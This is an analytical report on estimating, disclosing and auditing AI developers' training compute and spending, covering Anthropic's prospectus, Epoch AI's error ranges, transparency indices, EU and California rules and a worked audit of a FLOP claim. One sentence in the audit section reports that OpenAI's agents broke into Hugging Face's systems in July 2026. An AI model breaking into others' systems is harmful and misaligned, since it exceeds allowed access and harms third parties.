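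The New York Times' tally was 10% below Anthropic's official total, but the gap for signed contracts may have been larger. If the $150 billion was still under negotiation and Anthropic's total covered only signed contracts, the tally included items that the official figure left out. Sacra's summary doesn't explain whether the official total includes the full value of the cancellable SpaceX contracts. Including or excluding that value could change the total by up to $120.5 billion.

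Eight days later Anthropic raised its total to $900.9 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) called a direct comparison with the September figure "imprecise" because so much of the spending extends to 2045. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is probably more useful for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

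### When two estimates agree

International Business Times attributes the $807 billion tally to MarketWatch, while Muppidi and Hirsch attribute it to the New York Times. Tom's Hardware and thezvi both arrived at roughly $800 billion. All of these counts used the same prospectus, so their agreement is a check on the addition but not on whether the right contracts were included.

Better evidence comes from people with access to different records. Where's Your Ed At reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of 2025, based on sources who knew its Amazon bills. Anthropic later reported $4.381 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the same period. That would put Amazon's share at 61%, which is plausible because Anthropic also rented many chips from Google. This is a weak test, since a wide range of figures would have seemed plausible,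 but an invented or badly mistaken one could have failed it.

The prospectus also helps with a conflict that Epoch AI couldn't resolve. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 75% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's. Using the $7.33 billion reported in the prospectus raises the cloud bill figure to only 45%.

The filed quarterly figures partly support Epoch AI's explanation that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic's compute expense was about $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $2.95 billion in the fourth and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests an annual rate of about $12.6 billion at the end of December. If OpenAI was spending about $24 billion a year by then, Anthropic was spending around 53% as much. Timing therefore explains about a third of the conflict. Cheaper chips or an error in OpenAI's memo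 could explain the rest.

### Confidence grades and error ranges

Most AI models have no official compute figure to check estimates against, so readers depend on Epoch AI's confidence grades to judge how far off an estimate might be. Each model gets a single grade for its training compute, parameter count and amount of training data, based on whichever is least certain. The compute figure may therefore be more certain than the grade suggests.

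If an entry of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is graded "Confident" (within a factor of three), the true value is probably between 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵, so the model is probably above the EU's regulatory threshold and below California's. If the entry is graded "Likely" (within a factor of ten), the range is 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶, and the model could be on either side of both thresholds. Someone who copies only the central figure leaves out this difference in precision.

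There is some evidence that the narrowest grade, within a factor of three, is reasonable for well-documented models. Erben and colleagues found that the two counting methods differed by a factor of only 1.4 on average. The grades are much harder to test for secretive developers. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Epoch AI's "Speculative" estimate for GPT-4 is off by a factor of two or twenty.

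Anthropic's accounts provide a test of Epoch AI's error ranges for the company's spending. For the reported cloud bills, Epoch AI gave 90% intervals of $2.08 billion to $3.0 billion for 2024 and $5.67 billion to $8.16 billion for 2025. Anthropic's figures of about $2.4 billion and $7.33 billion fall inside them. The rate of about $3.7 billion a year at the end of 2024 is also within Epoch AI's interval, but this isn't a separate test because it depends partly on the same bills.

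Two successes are encouraging but can't show that the ranges contain the true value as often as claimed. Ranges that contained it only 70% of the time would pass two independent tests in a row about half the time. Ruling out such ranges at the usual 5% significance level would take nine successes in a row. Epoch AI's two tests also aren't independent, because it assumed that errors in the two bills were correlated. If The Information's sources defined cloud spending too narrowly in one year, they probably did so in the other.

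### Models missing from the database

Errors in individual entries affect long-run trends less than they affect counts of models above a legal threshold. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning used Epoch AI's database to forecast such counts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

Kumar and Manning caution that selection effects in Epoch AI's database could affect their results. These are biases that arise because the cases people can observe differ from the ones they can't. The database's compilers are more likely to notice a famous release than a model that a company uses only internally. They also need enough information to estimate a model's compute, and more than 60% of the models in the database have no compute figure. A count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP may miss few if the models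 without figures are disproportionately small, but it could be far too low if they include many large models from secretive companies.

A bias in the other direction can arise even when estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. For example, if 40 models are just below a threshold and 10 are above it, and estimation errors put a fifth of each group on the wrong side, eight models move up and two move down. The database then shows 16 models above the threshold instead of 10. This overcounting happens whenever many more models are just below a threshold than just above it, which is common near the frontier.

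A larger database alone won't reduce either problem. Correcting them would require information about the missing models, such as a confidential list that regulators hold, or official compute figures for a random sample of the entries.

### How caveats get lost

Several publications repeated one estimate of Anthropic's spending with only some of its warnings. Epoch AI used reports from The Information to divide the company's 2025 expenses into compute and other costs. Anthropic had projected a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of about $9.7 billion. Compute of $6.8 billion would then be 70% of the total.

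Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent in AI* (2026), a blog's copy of a ZeroHedge article, repeated Epoch AI's caveat that the Anthropic figures were "more speculative" than those for two Chinese companies. Longport, an online brokerage, also mentioned "a degree of speculation", but then wrote that the data "paint a clear picture" of how important computing resources had become. Neither passage gave an error range, so readers couldn't tell whether 70% meant 65% to 75% or 50% to 90%.

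According to figures Reuters reported from the draft prospectus, total operating expenses were $12.65 billion, of which compute made up 58%. The estimate for compute was only 7% too low, but it left $2.9 billion for everything else, little more than half of the actual $5.3 billion. A projected loss of this kind leaves out depreciation and often share-based pay, which could explain much of the difference. The headline claim that compute costs more than talent still holds for Anthropic, since everything other than compute came to 42% of expenses.

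Headlines omit more qualifications than articles do. NDTV Profit's headline referred to "$750B In Cloud Liabilities", but the article warned readers not to interpret the amount as $750 billion of booked cloud liabilities. An organisation can also omit the error range when it repeats its own estimate. Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter said that OpenAI's gigawatts convert to "~1.7 million" H100-equivalents, while its documentation gives almost the same central estimate with a wide interval.

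People who check how a figure was produced before reusing it can also add caveats. Epoch AI added an error range to The Information's cloud bill figures, which had none, and International Business Times explained that the $807 billion tally combined firm commitments with potential spending.

### Lessons from sustainability ratings

Investors have a similar problem with firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of these raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between two raters' scores, compared with above 0.9 for the major credit-rating agencies.

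Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement among raters into scope, measurement and weighting. Raters differ in scope when one includes a topic, such as lobbying, that another ignores. They differ in measurement when both assess labour practices but one uses staff turnover and the other counts lawsuits. They differ in weighting when they give the same topic different amounts of influence on the final score. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weighting for 6%.

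These categories work well for compute and spending figures. The dispute over Anthropic's commitments is mostly about scope, meaning which contracts to include. The gap between a gross margin of 44% and one of 85% is also mostly about scope. The two estimates of OpenAI's chips, one from power and one from spending, differ in measurement. Someone who knows which kind of disagreement they face can ask for a definition if it is about scope, or better records if it is about measurement.

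Weighting matters only when an analyst combines several components into one score, as PitchBook does in its rating of Anthropic. PitchBook gives five components weights between 15% and 25%, for an overall score of 8.2, and equal weights would give 8.1. Revising a single component changed the score more. After SpaceX disclosed its contract with Anthropic, PitchBook raised its score for "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0, which added 0.45 to the total.

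That revision also resembles another pattern Berg and colleagues found, in which a rater's overall view of a company seems to influence the scores it gives on individual topics. PitchBook argued that a contracted price is easier to analyse than a variable one, but the supplier is a competitor that can leave on 90 days' notice, so it's strange to treat the contract as evidence of independence. One case isn't enough to establish that PitchBook's favourable view of Anthropic affected the score.

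Sustainability ratings differ from estimates of AI spending because there is no true sustainability score, so Berg and colleagues could measure disagreement but not error. Anthropic's accounts, by contrast, record how much it spent on compute in 2025. The study's percentages also can't be applied to AI developers, because they describe hundreds of companies that all six raters had scored, while only a handful of AI developers have even two independent compute estimates. Sustainability raters also choose much of their own evidence, whereas many estimates of AI spending come from the same few leaks, so analysts could largely agree even when their figures are wrong.

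## Why the figures are withheld or hard to use

Outsiders have to estimate training compute because most developers don't publish it, sometimes deliberately. Other figures are public but hard to find or compare.

### How much developers disclose

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, seven of which wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could respond before its scores became final.

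The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 (often quoted as 40) in 2025. This drop overstates the decline in disclosure, because the team had also changed the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed exactly the same. The mix of companies changed too. For eight companies whose scores can be worked out for both years, the average fell only from about 53 to 47. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, but big gains by IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, partly offset these falls. The Brazilian business magazine Exame called the change a plunge in the headline of *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), though it advised care in the article because of the new criteria.

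Companies' answers to the same question in different years are better evidence of a decline in disclosure. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, and AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025.

A change in Meta's reporting made its compute easier to estimate, though Wan and colleagues also count it as a partial step backwards. Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2024, but in 2025 it reported 7.38 million H100-hours for its Llama 4 models and no number of chips. At 40% utilisation, those hours come to about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the models combined. A number of chips alone isn't enough to make that estimate.

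The Index's nine compute indicators cover the FLOP used in the final training run, the FLOP used for the whole project including experiments, the length of the final run, the hardware, the compute provider, energy, carbon emissions, water, and how the company divides its compute among teams.

| Companies | Compute indicators satisfied, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
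| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, most of them by saying that they use their own data centres. On the other indicators, the 11 companies besides IBM and Writer together earned five of a possible 88 points.

IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose the FLOP used in their final training runs, and their models are cheap by current standards. IBM put the cost of building Granite 3 8B at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues note that the models with the highest estimated training compute come from the most secretive developers, so the published figures aren't a fair sample of the field.

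Even these two costs are hard to compare. IBM attributed $2 million, or 20% of its total, to the final pre-training run. Writer attributed $6 million to "compute" and about $1.5 million to research and development. Wan and colleagues took this to mean that the final run accounted for 80% of Writer's total, but if the $6 million also paid for experiments, the final run's share was smaller.

Models that anyone can download aren't much better documented. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Their software searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked paper for signs of the chips used in training. A strong sign, such as a reference to Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough on its own, and they used a language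 model to assess weaker ones. The software found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models and no sign of any chip for more than 40%.

The share of models without a real disclosure could be higher than that, because a reference to CUDA may come from instructions for running the model rather than training it. It could also be lower, since the software didn't look for every chipmaker and some developers name their chips only in Chinese-language announcements. The study didn't track chip-hours, so its results don't help estimate training compute.

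Ríos and colleagues report that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models, and that developers themselves disclosed it for fewer. News reports have linked both OpenAI and Anthropic to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither has disclosed which chips it used to train each model.

### The trade-secret argument

Anthropic gave the same one-sentence reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information is proprietary. Google told the Index team that it endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring training compute but doesn't publish the results. It said that FLOP totals and parameter counts, combined with the architecture and a summary of the training data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It also said that bad actors could use the numbers for reverse engineering, and that these risks outweigh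 the benefits.

The argument depends on four premises:

- Competitors don't already know the figures well enough.
- Combined with other details, the figures would reveal choices that Google keeps secret.
- Competitors or attackers could use that knowledge.
- The resulting harm would be greater than the benefit to the public.

A company that doesn't want to publish an exact figure right away could instead publish a rounded total, wait a year, or give only a range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

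Competitors probably know more than the public does. OpenAI, for instance, had an estimate of Anthropic's power capacity to show its investors. A "Confident" estimate from Epoch AI already narrows a model's training compute to a range about as wide as a tenfold band, so competitors would learn little from an official band for that model. They would learn much more about a model with a "Speculative" estimate, and Google could fairly reply that an official band would replace their guess with a confirmed range.

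Google's point about combining figures is correct, as the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D shows. If a competitor knows that a model has 200 billion active parameters and the developer publishes a total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the competitor can calculate that the model trained on about 25 trillion tokens. Rounding the total to one digit hides little, because the competitor can still narrow the token count to between 21 and 29 trillion. Publishing only a band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP hides more, since the token count could then be between 8 and 83 trillion.

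But even an exact compute total doesn't reveal the number of tokens unless the number of parameters is also known. Google disclosed no model size to the Index, so it could publish a total and keep the rest secret. Its objection is stronger against the Index's full list of questions than against a single compute figure. Google would probably reply that competitors can guess a model's size from its price and speed, or learn it from a leak, and that it can't retract a published total.

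Such knowledge would have some value to a competitor, because seeing what a leading developer chose could save it some experiments. Final training runs take only a minority of research compute, as Denain and Wu found, and much of the rest goes to finding out what works. Delaying publication would reduce this advantage. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than about six months old, so a total published a year late would usually describe a model that most customers had stopped using. A developer could object that it often builds new models on old ones, so an old total may still describe part of a current product.

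Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure is largely a matter of choice, since some companies disclose nearly everything and others almost nothing. That doesn't refute Google's argument, because IBM and Writer have much less to lose from disclosure. Meta is a better counterexample, since it published the parameters, tokens and FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B. But Meta was also giving the model away, so competitors could inspect the architecture anyway.

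The security argument is weaker. A FLOP total contains no information about a company's defences or how to get past them. Google and Anthropic both disclose enough about their measures against model theft to earn a point in the Index, so they evidently consider some security information safe to publish. If they think exact numbers are riskier than general descriptions, they could publish the figures in bands.

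Google would bear the harm of disclosure while most of the benefit would go to others, so its own judgement can't settle whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Reporting compute in bands with edges at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would show whether a model exceeds the EU's or California's threshold. A company could still object that a series of bands would show competitors when it had moved to a larger scale, but that harm seems small for developers that already advertise how much they have spent on data centres. The trade-secret argument justifies withholding exact totals for current models, but it is much less convincing for bands or old totals.

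### What companies choose to publish, and when

The three highest scorers in the Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know how the developer made it. But one company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. Another said its team was too busy, and a third said it wasn't an AI developer.

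All five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. They also point out that strong results on capability tests help sell a model, while publishing its risks can lead to lawsuits.

Companies can also time the release of compute figures for good publicity. OpenAI satisfied none of the compute indicators in 2025. Then in January 2026 it published three years of capacity figures to show that its revenue grows with compute. Such figures are useful, but outsiders can't expect a company to keep publishing them once they stop supporting its case.

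Asking for specific information also seems to help. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, although companies willing to write a report were probably already more open. In 2025, the team gave companies example answers for the first time, and nearly all of IBM's answers copied the examples' format.

### What the law makes public

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has to count a model's training compute to know whether it passes 10²⁵ FLOP, but the public may never see the result. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that developers are expected to meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential documents. The main exception is a public summary of the training data, whose official template has no section on compute. The EU's Code of Practice,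 a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, encourages developers to consider publishing what they document. According to Wan and colleagues, the limits of the Act itself prevented the Code from going further.

California also has a law on training data, AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of their datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the range of the number of data points among the required statistics. This range is close to a band for D, one of the two quantities in the compute formula, so Californian lawmakers have already accepted a version of banded disclosure. Readers still can't calculate total FLOP from it, because developers can keep the number of parameters secret.

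Rules for selling shares have forced more disclosure. In 2025 Anthropic treated this kind of information as proprietary, but a year later it published its quarterly compute costs because it wanted to list on the stock market. However, a prospectus is written for investors, and Anthropic's is of little help in determining whether Claude exceeds a legal threshold.

### Public figures that are hard to use

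Filings can contain blanks, such as the contract total in Anthropic's October prospectus. Google and Meta told the Index team that they own their data centres, but this doesn't show how much of that capacity their AI researchers use. A developer that rents its chips may not know some figures. For example, it would need its cloud provider to supply the energy use, and its contract may forbid publishing that figure. The Index team generally awards the point if a company explains such an obstacle and names the other party, so a company can earn the point without disclosing a figure.

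Figures also become hard to compare over time when a company changes how it reports them. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 of Google's chips. In 2025 it was less precise about a newer model, reporting "about 1,500 processors", about 60% of them from Nvidia, without separating the A100s from the much faster H100s.

Finding the figures takes a lot of work because companies put them in different places. For the six companies that didn't write their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched both by hand and with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found information that the human team had missed. It did worse on training data and compute, where it added at most one item per company and missed up to eight that people had found. Wan and colleagues think this is because such facts tend to be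 buried in a few long documents that require close reading. Newer models may well do better.

Permission to reuse the data is less of a problem, at least for the main collections. Epoch AI's terms are permissive, and Ríos and colleagues have released their code and dataset.

### The EU's training-data summaries

There is no evidence yet of what happens when a law requires AI developers to publish their training compute in a standard form. The closest comparison is the EU's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The six-page template covers the developer and model, the sources of the data, and how the developer processed it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, nine days after the Commission published the template, but enforcement only began a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the requirement took effect have until August 2027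 to comply.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five training data summaries by 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI hadn't published any. The researchers assessed the five with 242 metrics for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. The summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got straight A's.

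Blankvoort and colleagues, who had support from Mozilla and favour strict enforcement, argue that rich companies have no excuse if small open-source teams can write a good summary. This is convincing about the workload, but it leaves out legal risk. A company facing copyright lawsuits has much more to lose by listing its sources.

Coverage was much better by 2 December 2026, four months after enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which produced the assessment, listed 80 summaries in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, including those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The prospect of fines probably explains part of the increase, but developers had also released many new models, and the tracker doesn't show when each summary appeared.

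Of the 64 graded summaries, only three got D+ or lower for transparency, but 27 did for usefulness. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. A high grade doesn't prove that a summary's contents are true. Shen and colleagues explain that it is extremely hard to verify a description of training data by examining only the finished model.

The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. These include several IBM models and two from Writer, the only companies with full marks for compute in the Transparency Index. Either openness in a voluntary index is a poor guide to legal compliance, or the summaries exist somewhere the researchers didn't look. The Lab calls its list preliminary and says that finding the summaries has been its biggest challenge, because companies have no consistent way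 of publishing them.

### Three gaps in disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues identify three reasons why rules on training data fall short, and each applies to compute with some changes.

The "specification gap" is a mismatch between a rule's purpose and the information it requires. People who want to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal data need a way to search the training set, but current laws require only a general description of it. A rule that simply required "training compute" would have the same weakness, because people want the figure for different purposes.

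| Question | Smallest disclosure that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the model above a legal threshold? | A band, with the counting rule the developer used |
| How fast is training compute growing? | Rounded totals, published up to a year late |
| How much computation did it take to develop the model? | Research compute, including experiments and failed runs |
| Is the developer's total correct? | Chip-hours and activity records, shown to an examiner |

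Only the last two purposes require information that a developer could reasonably call sensitive, and the records needn't be public. Lawmakers could therefore avoid much of the trade-secret dispute by choosing the purpose first.

Disclosure rules can require more than anyone checks. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels, which campaigners often present as a model for AI, as a warning. In random samples taken in 1994, 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

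AB 2013 has similar problems. It does not name an agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, whereas fines under the AI Act's transparency provisions can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Private claimants in California would have to show that the missing disclosure cost them money. A developer might sensibly prefer a small fine to publishing facts that could help a copyright holder sue.

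Compute is easier to check than training data in one respect, because a large training run leaves bills, power records and chip logs. But the developer and its suppliers hold those records, and outsiders can't tell from the finished model how much computation went into it. Copyright holders have a strong financial reason to challenge false or missing disclosures about training data, but no private party has an equivalent reason to challenge compute figures. Investors come closest, but they care mostly about spending.

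The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is accurate and complete, because the disclosure may not change anyone's behavior. Shen and colleagues doubt that customers can put pressure on developers over training data if every good model relies on similar sources. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. When American law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky for companies than leaving it out. With a compute threshold, over-reporting brings extra duties, so a developer would be more likely to look for a counting rule that gives a low total.

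Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret complicated information for everyone else. They also recommend a common format and a single website for all the reports. The EU's template standardises what a summary contains, but developers still decide where to publish it, and the Lab's researchers have had to search for each one.

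## What an audit of compute and spending could establish

Someone has to check compute figures against records that only the developer and its suppliers hold. A common format and a single website would make the figures easier to find, but not more accurate.

An audit needs an independent examiner, access to the records and a signed opinion. It also needs a precise claim, such as a FLOP total, and a criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether the claim is right.

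Estimates from public data lack a company claim to check, access to the company's records, or both. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, but Anthropic had never published a chip count that Epoch could examine. Erben and colleagues came closer to an audit with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta had published a total they could test. But when their two methods disagreed, they couldn't check the job records to find out why.

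Without a criterion, an auditor could honestly sign either the lowest or the highest total for the distilled model in the earlier example.

### What a financial auditor checks

Anthropic's prospectus contains audited annual accounts. In the United States, the auditor of such accounts gives an opinion on whether the financial statements and their notes present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under US accounting rules. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

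The auditor's opinion applies only to the periods it specifies, so it covers Anthropic's compute expense for 2025 but none of the 2026 figures. Auditors often review interim accounts, but a review gives much less assurance than an audit because it mostly consists of asking managers questions and looking for figures that seem unusual.

The auditor's opinion in a prospectus covers the accounts, but not the description of the business, its risks or management's view of the results. If a company gave its capacity in gigawatts in the business description, the figure would be unaudited even though it appeared in the same document as the audited accounts. The company would still be legally liable for a false statement, which is a good reason to trust a prospectus more than a blog post.

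Even within the audited accounts, the auditor looks only for errors large enough to matter to investors. For a company that makes a loss, a common rule of thumb for that threshold is 0.5% to 1% of total expenses. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, so its threshold might be $63 million to $127 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 32 to 63 million H100-hours, and Meta used about 31 million to train Llama 3.1 405B. An error as large as the compute cost of such a training run might therefore not change the auditor's opinion.

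The audit opinion can't confirm a FLOP total because the accounts don't contain one. It covers the split between training and serving only to the extent that the accounts report it. Anthropic reports cost of revenue and research and development separately, so its auditor would need to check that the company had a reasonable method of dividing compute costs between them and applied it consistently. But more than one method can be reasonable, and an auditor could have accepted either way of charging for short-term chips in the earlier example. The accounts also don't separate final training runs from other research. If a note to the accounts gave the cost of those runs, the opinion would cover that note too.

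### An audit of one claim

Suppose a developer claims that a model used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor and the developer agree to apply the European Commission's rule for cumulative compute, with a margin of 30% either way, so the auditor must decide whether the total lies between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10²⁵. That whole range is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Under the same counting rule, the model would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ only if the developer had left out as much compute as it declared.

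Before opening any records, the auditor can work out what traces such a run should have left. On H100s with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 35.1 million chip-hours

That is about three months on 16,000 chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $70 million. At 1,450 watts per chip, they would draw about 23 megawatts and use around 51 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

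| Record | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs, from the software that assigns work to chips | Which jobs ran, on how many chips, for how long | Jobs that someone deleted or misnamed |
| Model files and token counts | The inputs to the formula 6 × N × D | Failed runs and text from other models |
| Chip inventory | The most computation the developer's own fleet could have done | Chips that a partner supplied |
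| Cloud bills | The chip-hours another company charged for | What the chips did, or whether they ran at all |
| Power data | When the chips were busy | Which model they were working on |

No single record is enough, so the auditor has to check the records against each other. In a hypothetical case, the developer rents 30,000 H100s for 180 days and owns none. The bills and the inventory both give 129.6 million chip-hours. According to the job logs, 35.1 million went to the declared run, 40 million to experiments and other models, and 45 million to serving customers, while the chips stood idle for 5 million. That leaves 4.5 million hours unexplained. If the developer had secretly used all of them on this model at the same speed, they would have added 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be 5.6 × 10²⁵, which is still within the margin, so the auditor can accept the claim without explaining the missing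 hours.

Relabelled work is a bigger danger than missing hours because the totals still add up. A developer could record part of the training as an experiment for another model, or record synthetic data generation as serving customers, since both consist of forward passes. The auditor can check the reported serving hours against an estimate of the computation required, using two operations per parameter for each token customers received. This check is loose because utilisation varies a lot when a model serves customers.

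Sampling is a better test. The auditor picks chip-hours at random from the 85 million labelled as experiments or serving and finds out what the chips were really doing. If a share f of those hours is mislabelled, the chance that n samples include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To hide another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would have to mislabel about 35 million hours, or 41% of the pool. Five samples would then have a 93% chance of including mislabelled work. If only 1% of the pool were mislabelled, the auditor would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance, but an omission that small would change the model's total by only about 2%. These probabilities hold only if the auditor can recognise mislabelled work, which requires access to the code and to people who can explain it.

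Runs on chips outside the known fleet are the hardest to find. A partner might have done some of the training on its own chips, or the developer might have bought text from another company's model. The auditor can use financial records to search for payments to suppliers missing from the company's list, and can ask the known suppliers to confirm what they provided. The payment search would miss a free arrangement between partners.

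The developer might also have started from an older model and left out the compute used to train it. The prediction error at the start of the training log can help reveal this. For a model with random settings, the error on the usual scale is about the natural logarithm of the number of different tokens the model can produce, or 11.8 for 128,000 tokens. A run that starts far below this probably began with a trained model.

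The auditor could reasonably state that the total was within 30% of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rule, provided the list of suppliers was complete. Without that condition, the auditor would be claiming more than the evidence supports.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels apply to safety and security audits, in which an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices. Compute is relevant because a developer might have a risky model that the auditor doesn't know about, and a large training run is hard to hide from someone who knows how all the chip-hours were used.

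| Level | Evidence on compute | Undisclosed training runs it could detect | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about its training | None | $300,000–600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2 | Records of how the company allocates compute, and samples of training logs | None | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Detailed accounting for compute, with cryptographic proof of where records came from | Major runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
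| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Even fairly small runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain and that the dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They write that auditors at these lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute usage on trust.

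An AAL-1 audit would add almost no evidence beyond the developer's word for the claim of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An AAL-2 auditor could check that the declared run used roughly that much compute, but would assume that the samples were representative and that the company wasn't actively deceiving anyone. Concluding that no other large run contributed to the model would require an AAL-3 audit.

The levels combine several kinds of access, though, and an auditor checking one number doesn't need them all. AAL-3 includes access to the inner workings of every model and continuing access to internal communications about safety, neither of which the worked audit needs. That audit depends mainly on logs, bills and supplier confirmations, so it could examine compute more thoroughly than a general AAL-2 audit without meeting all the demands of AAL-3. If it cost $1 million, that would be about 1.4% of the $70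 million rent for the run.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses "compute" to mean the auditor's resources, not training compute. The researchers measured it by the size of the neural network that did the auditing. "Data" means the number of queries the auditor could put to a model, and "access" means how much of the model's internal calculation the auditor could see. They varied all three in three tasks. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped one of the model's answers for another. It also mattered for spotting lies by language models, although most of the benefit came from seeing just one layer of the internal calculation.

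Goyal and colleagues' main idea is that an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another. A company that refuses access to its model's internals might allow more queries instead. Neither resource would let an auditor check a FLOP total, because a model's answers and internal calculations don't show how many operations produced the model. A compute auditor needs logs and documentation, which Goyal and colleagues mention as resources that future work could add. Some trades would still be possible. For example, a cloud provider's usage records could replace the developer's count of chip-hours, but not the records of what each job was for.

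Companies can also restrict the access they formally grant. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An auditor working under those terms could not have chosen which chip-hours to sample.

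### Cloud providers as witnesses

A developer that rents its chips can't easily alter its supplier's records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should help governments enforce AI rules by keeping records of large customers and checking what those customers report. Providers already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to calculate how much compute a job used and tell whether it was training or inference. Finding out what data a customer trained on would require access to the customer's code and data.

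The bills and usage data already exist, but a general duty to check developers' totals against them has only been proposed. The United States began to build part of such a scheme with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). An auditor can still get the records if the developer agrees to release them.

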